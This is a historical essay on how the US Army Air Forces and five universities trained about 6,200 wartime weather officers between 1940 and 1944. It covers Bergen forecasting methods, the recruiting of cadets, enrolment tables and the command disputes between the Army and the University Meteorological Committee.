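# The wartime training of American military weather officers and the meteorology workforce after 1945

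## Who could forecast the weather in the United States in 1940, and why was that not enough?

Between 1940 and 1944, the United States Army's air arm and five American universities trained about 6,200 weather officers, commissioned officers who could analyse a weather map and predict the weather from it. The Army called its air arm the Air Corps until June 1941 and the Army Air Forces (AAF) after that. Most trainees entered as cadets, who would receive a commission when they finished the course. When the programme began, the whole country had 377 qualified forecasters. By the time it ended, the AAF had more weather officers than weather posts, and many graduates went on to careers in meteorology, which American universities had hardly taught twenty years earlier.

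### What forecasters and observers did

At Army weather stations, observers measured and recorded the weather, maintained the instruments and plotted incoming reports on maps. Forecasters analysed the maps, wrote the forecasts, briefed aircrews and supervised the observers. Forecasters were much harder to train, according to Walters (1952), *Weather Training in the AAF, 1937-1945*, a study for the Air Force's historical division. A recruit could learn an observer's work, much of it routine, at a weather station, but a forecaster needed enough mathematics and physics to follow the theory, which required lectures and textbooks. A 1939 estimate put the share of Army recruits capable of weather work at only 2 per cent.

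The airlines also employed forecasters. According to the historian Turner's *Weather Workers*, an airline forecaster in the late 1930s began his shift by decoding a long string of observations from the teletype. Plotting and analysing them took up to three and a half hours of his eight-hour shift, and the office redrew its maps four times a day. Only then could he work out what weather each flight would meet and brief the pilot.

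Pilots needed information that the public forecast left out. Since 1870 the national weather service had concentrated on conditions at the ground, which mattered to farmers, shippers and commodity traders. A pilot had to see the runway to land, so he needed to know the ceiling (the height of the cloud base) and the visibility at his destination. He needed to know where water droplets would freeze onto his wings and reduce their lift. He also needed to know the winds at flying height, since a tailwind could make a longer route quicker.

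For bombing, forecasters also had to predict whether the crew would be able to see the target. *The AAF Weather Service*, a chapter of the official AAF history, gives an example from 14 October 1943, when the area around Schweinfurt seemed to be the only part of Germany clear enough for daylight bombing. German forecasters had reached the same conclusion, and the Germans massed their fighters there. The American Eighth Air Force suffered its highest percentage loss up to that date.

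### Air masses and fronts

American forecasters in the 1920s worked mostly from experience and rules of thumb, such as that weather generally came from the west, high pressure went with cold, and low pressure meant rain. In 1916 the Weather Bureau's leading forecasters had published a manual with hundreds of charts and rules. Namias (1991), in *Francis W. Reichelderfer*, recalled that it was frustrating to read because the rules came without any physical explanation and many seemed to contradict one another.

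The alternative came from Bergen in Norway, where the physicist Vilhelm Bjerknes and a group of young Scandinavians developed a new way of analysing the weather in 1917 and 1918, when the First World War had cut them off from their usual foreign reports. Their method starts from the air mass, which *American air mass properties* (Willett, 1933) defines as an extensive portion of the atmosphere that is nearly uniform horizontally. Air becomes uniform by resting over one kind of surface, such as the snowfields of northern North America in winter or the warm water of the Gulf of Mexico, long enough for its temperature and moisture to adjust to that surface. When the air moves away, it changes only gradually and in ways that depend on its path, so a forecaster who knows where it came from already knows a good deal about it.

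Where two air masses meet, conditions change abruptly. The Bergen group called this boundary a front, with the battle maps of the war in mind. The boundary slopes because the cold air is heavier and pushes in under the warm air. The warm air rises and cools, and its moisture condenses into cloud and rain. A cold front, where cold air is advancing, typically brings showers and strong upward currents, while steady rain falls ahead of a warm front. Fleming (2017), in *Carl-Gustaf Rossby*, explains that the storms of the middle latitudes grow from disturbances along the polar front, the long boundary between polar and tropical air.

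A forecaster using Bergen methods therefore found the fronts on the current map, judged their speed from earlier maps, and worked out when each would reach a given airfield and what cloud, rain and wind it would bring. This was far more useful to a pilot than knowing that a low was coming, but it required measurements that hardly existed. Forecasters recognised an air mass by its temperature and moisture at different heights, and before 1931 the Weather Bureau sampled the upper air mainly with kites that rarely rose above 5,000 feet. From July 1931 it paid private pilots $25 a flight to carry instruments up from four cities at five in the morning, but only if they reached 13,500 feet. The scheme had grown to thirty stations by 1937, and twelve pilots had died flying for it by 1938. The Bureau then changed to radiosondes, instruments that hang from a balloon and radio their readings to the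 ground. It had 34 radiosonde stations in 1940.

### Why the Weather Bureau was slow

The Bureau employed more forecasters than anyone else and ran the national observing network, yet it adopted Bergen methods only in the later 1930s. Byers (1960), in *Carl-Gustaf Arvid Rossby*, blamed leaders he considered unimaginative and forecasters he described as "half-educated practitioners" who had risen through the ranks. Byers had been Rossby's student and then his colleague, and he was writing a memorial to a friend who had quarrelled with the Bureau, so his verdict needs some discounting. But Namias's recollections partly support it. He also remembered a Bureau where people thought forecasting should be learned by apprenticeship. Around 1938, by his account, some men in top jobs still believed that rain came from the mixing of warm and cold air, an idea that elementary physics disproves.

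Other explanations are more favourable to the Bureau. Turner notes that retraining the staff and reorganising their work was difficult, and that Congress rarely paid for upper-air observations. A contemporary report in *Time* also listed lack of funds first among the Bureau's reasons for delaying. *Modernization and Innovation in the Weather Bureau* accepts that the Bureau was obstinate before 1934 but argues that critics have exaggerated its backwardness, since the Bergen techniques won general acceptance only in 1928 and did not transfer easily to a continent with a very different geography.

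The British record supports the milder view. A delegation from the Meteorological Office endorsed the new methods after visiting Bergen in 1920, but fronts did not appear in its public daily forecast until 1933, partly because analysts across Europe could not agree on where the fronts were without better soundings of the upper air. The newspaper report *Study of Atmosphere* shows that by December 1934 the American Bureau was developing air-mass analysis on the advice of President Roosevelt's Science Advisory Board, a few years later than the British. Rossby had studied American weather maps with the Bureau's forecaster Richard Weightman and concluded in 1926 that reliable storm forecasts would need a denser network of observations. The cost of that network would have slowed even a willing Bureau.

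### Rossby, the Navy and the airlines

People on the edge of the profession took up the Bergen approach faster. Francis Reichelderfer, a naval officer who ran the Navy's small weather service from 1922 to 1928, worked in a corner of the Weather Bureau's map room, where the staff regarded him as harmless. He taught himself the approach from the Bergen group's publications and persuaded the Navy to send him to Norway for several months in 1931. The report he wrote there circulated among Navy weather officers around the world.

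Carl-Gustaf Rossby, a Swede born in 1898, learned the methods in Bergen, where he joined the group at twenty with no knowledge of the atmosphere. He later took a degree in mathematical physics in Stockholm, and in 1926 he came to the Weather Bureau on a fellowship to apply the polar-front theory to American weather. He got on badly with the Bureau's administration. According to UChicago News' *UChicago’s meteorology program shaped the field of climate and weather prediction*, the breaking point was an unauthorised forecast he made for Charles Lindbergh's flight to Mexico City. In 1927 he left to work full time for the Daniel Guggenheim Fund for the Promotion of Aeronautics, a private foundation trying to get commercial flying started.

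The Fund had Rossby organise a weather service for a model airline between Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay. Until then the Bureau had placed its aviation stations mostly at airports along the routes. Rossby also recruited observers to the east and west of the route, so that his forecasters could see weather approaching from the side. Each observer reported wind, cloud, ceiling, visibility, temperature and pressure at fixed times, in a code that took about twenty seconds to read out. By the end of summer 1928 his men could gather and plot reports from more than 35 stations in under an hour. The airline chose among three routes according to the weather. Its pilots flew in sight of the ground and received an update by radio every fifteen minutes.

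The airline had no weather-related mishaps in 1928 and 1929. Two years on one route is weak evidence that the forecasts were good, but other airlines copied the arrangement, and by the late 1930s every major American airline had a meteorological division. The Bureau was more reluctant. Byers describes a reconciliation in which the Bureau accepted Rossby as a force for good and took over his service soon after it opened. Turner (2004), in *Carl-Gustaf Rossby and the Development of Aeronautical Meteorology*, dates the transfer to July 1929 and says an Assistant Secretary of Commerce told the Bureau to take over the service. The Bureau had at first refused, and the network nearly collapsed when the Fund's subsidy ran out. Turner's account is more specific and fits better with the Bureau's behavior at the time.

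By then Rossby was at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where in 1928 he had started the country's first complete meteorology programme, again with Guggenheim money. His first class was a handful of Navy officers whom Reichelderfer had arranged to send, and civilian graduate students followed a year later. Rossby's only colleague at the start was Hurd Willett, whom he had hired from the Weather Bureau and sent to Bergen for a year. At MIT Rossby also made his scientific name with his work on the long waves in the high-altitude winds that steer much of the weather below.

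Both outsiders later joined the Bureau's leadership. Reichelderfer became its chief in 1938, and in 1939 he brought Rossby back to Washington as assistant chief in charge of research and education. They set up a training course, with scholarships that let Bureau employees take graduate classes. Rossby stayed about two years before moving to the University of Chicago.

### Five new departments

In 1919 the Weather Bureau surveyed 433 American colleges and universities and found that 70 taught meteorology or climatology and only eight offered more than two courses. Two decades later five universities taught the subject at the level a forecaster needed: MIT, the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), New York University, the University of California at Los Angeles (UCLA) and the University of Chicago. At least two of these programmes were not yet well established in 1940, although the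 official history, *The AAF Weather Service*, calls all five "well-established".

Chicago first offered its course in the autumn of 1940. Earlier attempts to start meteorology there had failed for lack of resources. *The Genesis of Meteorology at the University of Chicago* (2001) traces the new institute, founded that October under Rossby and Byers, to a gift of $15,000 and the military's need for forecasters. Jakob Bjerknes, Vilhelm's son, was the head at UCLA. Early in 1940, Rossby had still been pleading with him to start a training programme in California. New York University had opened its department in 1938 and Caltech its programme in 1933. Of these schools, only MIT had been teaching meteorology for more than ten years.

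The teachers were much stronger than the institutions. Sverre Petterssen, another Norwegian of the Bergen group, had succeeded Rossby at MIT, so members of the group headed three of the five programmes. Gardner Emmons directed the course at New York. Irving Krick, at Caltech, was not part of the group and later clashed openly with it over his ideas on long-range forecasting.

Nobody had much reason to expand meteorology training faster before the war. Jobs in the field were scarce when Horace Byers finished his master's degree at MIT in 1932, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Horace Robert Byers*, and he went to work as a research assistant at an oceanographic institution.

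### The Army's own weather service

The Army's Signal Corps, the branch responsible for communications, organised the first national forecasting service in the United States in 1870, but in 1891 most of the work passed to a civilian bureau and the Army lost touch with the science for a generation. During the First World War the Signal Corps trained 550 men at a weather school in Texas, most of them as observers. After the war the effort shrank to almost nothing, and in the 1920s and early 1930s the Signal Corps sent about two officers a year to Rutgers University for a physics course that it hoped would help them with weather duties.

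Most of the Army's weather stations served its aircraft, and on 1 July 1937 the War Department transferred them to the Air Corps. There were about thirty in the United States and half a dozen in overseas possessions, run by 180 enlisted men and a handful of officers. That September the Air Corps opened a six-month school for enlisted forecasters, which graduated about fifty men a year.

Training officers was much slower, which Walters blames on Air Corps traditions. Only a pilot could apply, preferably one with at least four years' commissioned service and a recommendation from an officer who had already taken the course. Above all, the Air Corps sent no more than eight officers a year to MIT and Caltech. Early in 1940 it had fewer than 30 officers with advanced training in meteorology. The GHQ Air Force, its combat organisation, had 17 weather sections that each had a place for one such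 officer, but it had filled only four of those places. On 8 July 1940, when the Air Corps was expanding fast, the GHQ Air Force and the other tactical units had only one man between them assigned as a weather officer.

### The count of July 1940

Later that month a committee of the Weather Bureau, the Army and the Navy counted the country's qualified forecasters and estimated how many more the three services needed at once. Its figures, available to the Air Corps on 26 July, were these:

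| Employer | Qualified forecasters, July 1940 | Additional forecasters needed |
|---|---|---|
| Weather Bureau | 150 | 25 to 30 |
| Commercial airlines | 94 | no estimate |
| Army | 62 | 175 |
| Navy | 46 | 80 |
| Universities and others | 25 | no estimate |
| Total | 377 | 280 to 285 |

The total probably makes the supply of forecasters look better than it was. Many of the Bureau's 150 had learned by apprenticeship, before the Bureau adopted Bergen methods. The Army's 62 must have included some sergeants from the six-month school, since the Air Corps had fewer than 30 officers with advanced training. It is unclear how the committee decided which sergeants counted as qualified.

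Even if the numbers are taken at face value, the Army had few options. It needed almost three times as many new forecasters as it already had, and at eight officers a year the universities would have taken more than twenty years to supply them. It could not simply hire from the other employers either. The Bureau was short of forecasters itself, the airlines needed theirs to keep flying, and the 25 people in universities and elsewhere included those who would have to teach new forecasters. The Air Corps weather staff had already warned that there was "no appreciable reservoir" of trained forecasters. The committee recommended that the government turn to the universities.

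## How did a plan for 40 cadets grow to thousands, and who was in charge?

The Air Corps had begun to use the universities on a small scale before the July count came out. In late May 1940 it was planning to train many more aircrew and estimated that it would need 26 meteorology instructors to teach them. Its staff searched the files for men who had failed as student pilots but had studied enough mathematics and physics, and found twenty. In early July these men went to MIT for a ten-and-a-half-week summer course under Petterssen. They were flying cadets who would not fly, and their admission broke the custom that only pilots could train as weather officers. The Air Corps Weather Section then proposed to enlist 30 recent college graduates on the same terms, put them through the regular nine-month graduate course and commission them as reserve officers.

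General Henry Arnold, the chief of the Air Corps, approved the idea but asked for 40 men instead of 30. Then he saw the July figures, which put the Army's shortage at 175 forecasters. He wrote that he was "not satisfied", and Walters quotes him asking the staff, "why not make plans to cover the discrepancies?" The staff radioed the five universities to ask how many cadets each could take at most. The answers added up to 150, which became the target, though it was still less than the shortage.

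The universities were willing to help, and at Chicago the physicist Arthur Holly Compton championed the new institute as an "essential part of the contribution we can make to the national defense", according to UChicago News. Captain Arthur Merewether, who had headed the Weather Section since January 1940, examined every cadet application himself. He had been one of Rossby's students at MIT, as he recalled in the American Meteorological Society's *Interview of Arthur Merewether* (1991).

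### Class by class

The first class started in the autumn of 1940. The official AAF history gives its size as almost 150 cadets, but Walters counts 116, as does White (2006) in *Tuskegee (Weather) Airmen*, a study of the Army's Black meteorologists. Walters also records that 112 finished, so the lower figure is safer. Several Navy officers and some civilians bound for the Weather Bureau also took the course. The cadets lived much like the civilian students, choosing their own lodgings and having no uniforms or drill. In June 1941 those who had passed went to air bases for a month of military training and then received their commissions.

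The Air Corps announced a second class in the middle of May 1941 and had to close the rolls after eleven days. The 182 cadets who started that July were still studying when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. The Army wanted weather officers so urgently that it commissioned the class on 15 February 1942, six weeks early. That gave the AAF about 330 weather officers, but it thought it needed 1,000 to serve the 115 combat groups it was planning. It again asked the universities to take as many cadets as they could. All five took cadets in March 1942, and the three that could run two classes at once took more in September.

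The largest increase came that autumn. Brigadier General Harold McClelland, the AAF's director of technical services, returned from Britain convinced that the weather service was far too small, and the requirement soon rose to 10,000 weather officers by early 1945. McClelland went to Henry Houghton, a meteorologist at MIT, who consulted the other universities and agreed to a class of 1,750, about four times as large as any before it.

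They intended the class to start on 16 November 1942, and White dates it to that month. It more likely began on 4 January 1943, the date Walters gives in his list of classes, since the AAF's personnel staff were still worrying in December about how to fill the big class due in January. There cannot have been two classes of that size, because only about 2,750 cadets were taking the A course that spring at the universities and the Army's own school combined.

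| Start of class | Where | Cadets entering |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 1940 | Five universities | 116 |
| July 1941 | Five universities | 182 |
| 16 March 1942 | Five universities | 440 |
| September 1942 | New York, UCLA, Chicago | 400 |
| 4 January 1943 | Five universities | about 1,750 |
| 4 January 1943 | Grand Rapids | 586 |
| 29 March 1943 | Grand Rapids, then Chanute Field | 887 |
| 21 June 1943 | Three of the universities | 500 |
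| 4 October 1943 | Five universities | 1,400 to 1,700 |
| 4 October 1943 | Chanute Field | 467 |
| February 1944 | Chanute Field | 32 |

Walters gives two figures for the university class of October 1943. The higher one comes from a decision made in September, so it may be the planned size and 1,400 the number who turned up. By then the AAF had found that it needed far fewer weather officers than it had thought, and these were the last regular classes. The 32 men who started in February 1944 had failed or left the course earlier and got a second chance after protesting that their circumstances were unusual.

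### The Army's own school

The universities could not absorb everyone, so in January 1943 the AAF opened its own school at Grand Rapids, Michigan. It had first planned to use the site as a centre where complete weather units would assemble, collect their equipment and train together before going overseas, but during the planning it decided that relieving the crowded schools mattered more. Grand Rapids had about 400 teaching staff and at one point some 3,600 trainees. Walters calls it the largest school devoted only to weather training in American history. Most of the trainees were enlisted men learning to be observers, forecasters or radiosonde operators.

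Cadets at the Grand Rapids school followed the same curriculum as those at the universities, and their teachers had university training in meteorology. The American Council on Education, which advised colleges on how much credit to give for military courses, recommended the same credit for the Grand Rapids course as for the other five. The school lasted less than a year. The AAF closed it when the first cadets graduated in September 1943 and moved the second class to the AAF technical school at Chanute Field in Illinois.

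### Black cadets

The AAF put Black airmen in segregated flying units, but it trained their weather officers in the same classes as white cadets. White found Black cadets at all the schools except Caltech. The first was Wallace Reed, a mathematics graduate of the University of New Hampshire, who joined the July 1941 class at MIT and then ran the weather station at Tuskegee, Alabama, for nearly the whole war.

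The AAF admitted only as many Black weather trainees as its segregated units needed, a figure it set at seven in August 1941. In February 1943, fourteen were qualified or in training, while the AAF was planning for 10,000 weather officers. Qualified Black applicants who could not get in complained to William Hastie, the Secretary of War's civilian aide on Black servicemen. He resigned in January 1943 over the AAF's segregation policies.

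### How many finished

The table's entries total 6,760 to 7,060. *The AAF Weather Service* puts the number trained at about 6,200. If that counts only graduates, 8 to 12 per cent of the cadets failed or left, which is plausible for a hard course with strict admissions. White gives the same figure and specifies that these men received commissions, but he may have taken the number from the official history, so his figure is weak confirmation.

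Other figures are larger or smaller because they count different people. The requirement for 1945 was 10,000, which the AAF never met. That is also roughly the number of applicants accepted in the winter of 1942-43 for the A course and the preparatory B and C courses together, and most of the B and C students never reached the A course. The universities' totals are not limited to the AAF. According to MIT News, 994 military officers had completed the training at MIT by 1944, including 25 women, who probably came from the Navy, since the AAF's aviation cadets were men. Turner's biographical entry *Byers, Horace Robert* puts the number of forecasters trained at Chicago between 1940 and 1945 at about 1,700, a description that could include sailors and civilians.

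The figure of 6,200 excludes the Navy, which ran a similar but smaller programme, partly in the same classrooms. The services coordinated their weather work through the Joint Meteorological Committee. Merewether remembered that Reichelderfer chaired it for the Weather Bureau, while he represented the Army and an officer named Orville represented the Navy, and that they met often to sort out problems with observations and forecasts. The Army and Navy also competed for the same young men. In late 1942 the AAF's weather chief argued for recruiting straight from high school, partly because the Navy was signing up able students so quickly.

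### The University Meteorological Committee

By the autumn of 1942 the universities were doing most of the recruiting and selecting, and they were running short of suitable applicants. Army commanders were slow to release qualified men. In October McClelland proposed that the five universities form a committee to work more closely with the AAF. The AAF and each university appointed two members to this University Meteorological Committee (UMC). Rossby chaired its executive subcommittee and gave it an office in his institute at Chicago. Joseph Kaplan, a physicist at UCLA, ran the recruiting board until an admissions officer from MIT took over.

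Turner's description of the UMC as a "loose affiliation" of the university departments fits the academic side but leaves out how closely the AAF was involved. The AAF had two members on the committee and placed a branch of its personnel office in the UMC's rooms to deal with the Army on the committee's behalf.

The UMC advertised the programme, and its staff assessed the college transcripts of more than 30,000 applicants. A presidential order ended voluntary enlistment in December 1942, which removed most of the UMC's recruiting work, and it turned to monitoring the teaching and encouraging research. It set the examinations for the cadet course, drew up the B and C courses, and wrote standard tests for the colleges that taught them. Nobody had defined its authority over this work, though Walters writes that people "vaguely understood" it to have some sort of supervisory control.

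### Too many supervisors

In 1940 the question of who was in charge had hardly come up. Each university taught the cadets its own graduate course, and the professors settled any changes informally among themselves and with the staff in Washington. After the AAF reorganised in March 1942, a new Directorate of Weather in Washington ran the weather service, while the Technical Training Command ran the technical schools. That July the Command stationed one officer and five enlisted men at each university, and the cadets began wearing uniforms, parading and living in barracks.

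The directorate told these detachments that they would also represent it in matters of meteorological training, although it had no power over the Command. By September the directorate was complaining that drill and paperwork were disrupting the teaching. An order then confined the detachments to military and administrative duties, which eased the dispute for a few months. The Command seems to have known little about the courses it was overseeing. White describes a July 1942 letter in which the Command, having just learned that there were Black cadets in its meteorology classes, asked its district commanders for the cadets' names.

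In the autumn of 1942 Major General Robert Olds, commander of the Second Air Force, set up his own weather training, including a five-month forecasting course at the University of Utah. He blamed the weather service for failing to plan ahead and leaving his airfields short of forecasters, and he objected to having anyone on his bases who answered to another headquarters. The Directorate of Weather persuaded Arnold that it should keep control, declared training by individual commands "sub-standard" and had the courses stopped.

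It had some grounds for that. In March 1944 the weather service tested 32 of the Utah graduates, and 24 failed. The test does not show how much the organisers were to blame, because Olds had also accepted men with much less mathematics and physics than the cadet course required.

The UMC's arrival in November 1942 made matters worse. The committee assumed that it controlled the academic programme and answered only to the Directorate of Weather. The Technical Training Command disagreed. A civilian adviser who visited its headquarters in North Carolina in January 1943 found the generals resentful. Brigadier General Clinton Howard thought Chicago was too far away to run anything. Major General Walter Weaver, the commanding general, objected to outside control over any course under his command. Howard also thought that the AAF was training too many weather officers, and he proved right.

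The directorate was responsible for setting up training programmes and checking their quality, but its instructions had to pass through three other offices before they reached the officer at a university. At the Command's headquarters, the officer responsible for the meteorology courses knew little of their background and was slow to make decisions. Some professors gave up on the official route and wrote directly to the directorate, which declined to answer, saying it had no authority to.

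### The colleges against the professors

Small colleges became involved through the preparatory courses. Gordon Chalmers, the president of Kenyon College in Ohio, had offered the AAF the services of small colleges whose students were leaving for the war. Rossby and Kaplan disliked his plan for a year-long C course. They had more confidence in the larger universities and thought these could supply enough men through the six-month B course. The Directorate of Weather overruled the UMC and approved the C course.

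A special subcommittee of the UMC, headed by W. L. Hart of the University of Minnesota, looked after the two courses. Its members came to think that Rossby and his colleagues did not understand undergraduate teaching. Rossby feared that the courses would serve the colleges' interests more than the weather service's. Carl Allendoerfer, a mathematician at Haverford College who advised the AAF, reported that the schools wanted to work with the Army but resented being "appendages of the University of Chicago". He thought that only Hart had been willing to deal with the details, and that Rossby had made Hart's position untenable. Hart resigned as chairman in February 1943.

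The colleges had both pride and money at stake. Amherst, which had room for 1,000 to 2,000 soldiers, worried that it would lose a much larger contract with another Army training programme if it took one for at most 200 weather students. The Directorate of Weather had to fight off a proposal to hand all the AAF's college courses to the Army's supply organisation, which ran that larger programme.

### The settlement of February 1943

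Early in February 1943, the Directorate of Weather and the Technical Training Command agreed that all supervision of the A, B and C courses would run through the military chain of command. The AAF's director of individual training would approve every programme and any changes to it. The UMC became an adviser to the Command on training and to the directorate on research and technique. It could still study the curricula, but its recommendations on the A course would take effect only if the directorate accepted them and passed them down through military channels.

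The arrangement ended in March, when the AAF abolished the directorate and split its work among an office in Washington, the Command and a Weather Wing for the stations in the field.

On 18 April Rossby complained to Edward Bowles, a special assistant to the Secretary of War, that the United States was the only country in either world war whose leading meteorologists were "used merely for basic training purposes at the universities". He wrote that the people setting policy had taken at most an eight-month basic course. By his count, the two offices that now controlled the training together had no more than four officers who could pass as professional meteorologists.

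As an example, he said the UMC had asked the AAF's training staff to prepare charts for teaching tropical meteorology, in response to criticisms he accepted as legitimate. Thirteen days later he learned that nobody had started, and it was too late to use the charts with the class about to graduate.

Rossby was a party to the quarrel, and he offered no evidence for his claim about other countries. Eight months was roughly the length of the cadet course he and his colleagues taught, so he was in effect saying that their graduates were not fit to run the programme. The delay over the charts is stronger evidence, because it is specific and fits Walters's account of how slowly requests moved between the headquarters.

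Rossby did not get the UMC's authority back, but relations improved. In late spring the Command's meteorology officer moved his office to Chicago, and another trained weather officer took charge of meteorology when a new Training Command absorbed the old command. By September Rossby was a consultant to the office of the Secretary of War and was making proposals to the Chief of the Air Staff.

### What academic control achieved and what it cost

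After the war an American educator appraised the programme and identified four features that set it apart from most military courses at colleges. One was that the students had volunteered and civilians from the universities did much of the selection. Walters's account supports this, reporting that AAF headquarters gave up its right to review applications soon after Pearl Harbor and that admissions staff made most of the decisions. The modest losses between entry and graduation suggest that the staff chose well.

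Faculty committees, which the educator also credited with keeping the curriculum coherent, did so mainly from 1943 on. Until then the five universities taught different versions of the MIT course, and the Army pushed for a standard one. The Directorate of Weather asked every school for an outline, rejected those from the universities, and approved the one from Grand Rapids. Colonel Dan McNeal, who had learned meteorology at the Signal Corps school of 1918, wrote the approved outline.

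The educator's claim that the Army left academic matters entirely to academics is harder to accept. Walters notes that the Army had final authority throughout, and the record of particular decisions supports him. The UMC did win once, in the autumn of 1942, when the directorate wanted to cut the course from nine months to seven. Rossby resisted strongly, and the two sides agreed on 33 weeks, which the AAF's own members of the committee had suggested.

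The UMC lost the later disputes. In June 1943 it asked for a fourth eleven-week term of practical work. The Weather Wing and the Training Command supported the request, but the AAF's training staff refused because their policy was not to lengthen any technical course. That October a conference of weather officers had the universities drop their teaching on the weather of particular regions. Rossby protested that nobody could become a specialist on the whole world in 33 weeks, but the officers ignored him.

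The fourth feature was regular contact among professors, detachment commanders and AAF staff, who met at frequent conferences. The schools also sometimes exchanged instructors. This contact probably did more than the formal settlement to make the programme work, since the antagonism faded once the officers in charge were trained in meteorology and one of them had moved to Chicago.

Relying on the universities left a gap in the cadets' practical training. When the AAF asked for 30 hours of teaching on how to run a weather station, the professors replied that they had neither the instruments nor staff who had worked in one. In December 1942 the Directorate of Weather decided to set up a model weather station at each university, where cadets could practise the routine, but none existed by March 1943. The divided military command had delayed the work, because the AAF's training staff had to win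 the same arguments over equipment and secrecy again. The first two stations opened that summer, at Chicago and New York, when the 1,750 cadets of the January class were already in their last months.

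## How were enough qualified recruits found in wartime?

The professors designed the cadet course for people who already knew calculus and physics, so the Army could not fill it by ordering soldiers to attend. In 1940 an applicant needed an engineering degree, or another degree with two years of mathematics, including differential equations and integral calculus, and a year of physics. White adds that he had to pass the reserve officers' medical examination and be no older than 26 when commissioned. Few young men had ever had these qualifications, and once the country was at war, industry and the other services wanted them too.

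### Recruiting through the universities

In the late summer of 1940 the Air Corps had only weeks to find 150 cadets, and it relied on the placement offices and alumni associations of the five universities. MIT sent details of the course to 150 to 200 colleges in the East. Caltech ran a similar campaign in the West with Captain Ivan Farman, who supervised the Air Corps weather stations there, and Rossby distributed 200 application forms. Reichelderfer was recruiting for a separate government scheme to train 100 civilian meteorologists, and he agreed to steer up to half of them towards the Air Corps Reserve.

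These efforts produced 116 cadets, about three-quarters of the target. This recruiting probably favoured colleges with good connections. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Taking Army Course* (1940) names nine graduates of that small college among the 55 men chosen for MIT, nearly a sixth of the group. The same method filled the second class in eleven days in the spring of 1941, but that class had only 182 places.

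### Easier terms, almost the same mathematics

After Pearl Harbor the supply of qualified men shrank quickly. *The AAF Weather Service* attributes this to recruiting by the other services and the drafting of men at eighteen, when few had reached calculus. Many suitable men already in the Army went into other work and never came back to the weather service, partly because the AAF had done little to publicise the course in the camps. The boards that chose officer candidates did not see why meteorology was urgent.

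The first remedy was to protect students from the draft until a weather training class had room for them. In February 1942 representatives of the Air Corps, the universities, the Navy and the Weather Bureau proposed that qualified civilians enlist in a reserve and continue their degrees. The Army authorised this for college students in May. Students who enlisted became soldiers on inactive status, so the AAF had a claim on them while they finished the mathematics it wanted.

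The AAF also relaxed its entry standards in stages. Soon after Pearl Harbor it admitted men over 20 in their final year of college, and it opened the course to Army officers who would agree to three years of active duty with the Air Corps. In late spring it raised the age limit from 26 to 30, after a survey found many qualified men above the old limit. The weather service also argued that the job called for "mature judgment and emotional stability", which it thought more common in men over 26. In October 1942 the AAF cut the minimum from three years of college to two.

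Through all these changes, applicants still needed differential and integral calculus and a thorough course in physics. By October the AAF had dropped its stated preference for men who had also studied differential equations and vector analysis, and knowledge of heat and thermodynamics was now preferred but not required. The AAF and the universities had been reluctant to accept less academic preparation and had looked for every other concession first.

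### "Weather, University of Chicago"

By the autumn of 1942 these changes were no longer enough, so the UMC began a national recruiting campaign in November. It used newspaper articles, radio programmes and mailed advertisements to invite men with the right education to write to "Weather, University of Chicago" for a brochure and an application form. The UMC considered about half of those who replied to be potential weather officers. Some of its staff had experience judging college transcripts, which mattered because the content of a "physics" course could vary greatly between colleges.

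The campaign also sent speakers to campuses, including the AAF consultant Sarrel Gleason, who spent an afternoon in a Harvard common room in December. The Harvard Crimson's *New Meteorology Program Lowers Math Requirement* (1942) announced the visit and reported that about 85 per cent of those who finished the programme went overseas. After the talk, the Crimson reported that 85 per cent of those who finished the A course would receive commissions. At least one of these reports must be garbled, so some applicants probably had only a rough idea of what they were being offered.

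The earlier article also shows how reluctant the services were to release their recruits. Men in the Army's enlisted reserve could apply, but those in three Navy reserve programmes were "absolutely ineligible".

### The order of December 1942

On 5 December 1942 President Roosevelt ordered the armed services to stop taking volunteers on 15 December. The programme's largest class, 1,750 cadets, was due to start on 4 January. The AAF's personnel staff feared that they could not fill it and asked the War Department for permission to call up enough men from the Air Corps reserve. The War Department refused because it thought enough applications were pending, and suggested that the AAF ask the reservists to volunteer before the deadline.

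By the end of the month the AAF had persuaded the Secretary of War to allow an exception for a limited number of men until 31 January. Under this "voluntary induction", a man was legally a conscript but chose his assignment before the Army took him. He first applied to an aviation cadet examining board. If the board found him qualified, it gave him a letter to take to his local draft board, where he asked to be drafted within a set number of days. The Army then sent him to a basic training centre at Boca Raton, Florida, to wait for a place in a class.

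A version of the same procedure applied to the preparatory courses, but inductions were slow because draft boards had trouble understanding it. By 9 January, draft boards had inducted only 40 of the 1,692 civilians the UMC had accepted for the B course and 215 of the 1,346 accepted for the C course. The AAF had to postpone both courses by two weeks, partly because of these delays and partly because the colleges needed time to turn dormitories into barracks.

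Voluntary induction probably brought no more than several hundred men directly into the cadet course. The AAF was worried enough to ask again for the students it had enlisted in the reserve for meteorology, and this time it got them. It also asked for 1,000 reservists earmarked for communications training but was refused. By late March it had filled the classes due to start on 29 March and 21 June. The reserve scheme of the previous spring therefore seems to have supplied more cadets than voluntary induction did.

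The order changed how the UMC and the colleges recruited. The War Department allowed voluntary induction for only a few kinds of training and did not want it advertised, so college officials had to approach likely students in confidence. The department loosened this rule slightly in late January. The Harvard Crimson's *Meteorologists Needed for Army* describes a radio broadcast that 29 colleges and the AAF sponsored soon afterwards. The speakers told listeners that German forecasters had predicted the fog and low cloud that hid two German battleships from air attack.

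### Thirty thousand applications

The UMC stopped taking applications in early March 1943. By then its staff had screened more than 30,000 applicants for the three courses and accepted about 10,000. That spring about 2,750 cadets were taking the A course, 1,600 men the B course and 3,500 the C course. Almost two-thirds of the students, those in the B and C courses, therefore did not yet have the education that the A course required.

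| Course | Education needed to enter | Upper age limit | Months of training, including the A course |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Two years of college, with calculus and physics | 30 | 8 |
| B | College algebra, trigonometry, analytic geometry and a year of physics | 30 | 14 |
| C | High school diploma, with two years of mathematics and one of science | 21 | 20 |

A determined student could make up the difference between the entry requirements for the C and B courses in a few weeks. University Daily Kansan's *Classes Speed Up For Meteorology* (1943) reports that when a recruiter from the University of California visited the University of Kansas, ten students found that they lacked only analytic geometry for the B course. They dropped all their other classes and persuaded a dean, who was a mathematician, to teach them the subject for two and a half hours a day for three weeks. This saved each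 of them six months of training. Seven had already been accepted when the newspaper went to press.

### The argument over the preparatory courses

Colonel Don Zimmerman, the AAF's Director of Weather, set out the case for preparatory courses in November 1942. He did not think enough civilians had the necessary education to meet the requirement of 10,000 weather officers. He did not want to lower the standard for officers, so he proposed admitting people with less schooling and training them for longer.

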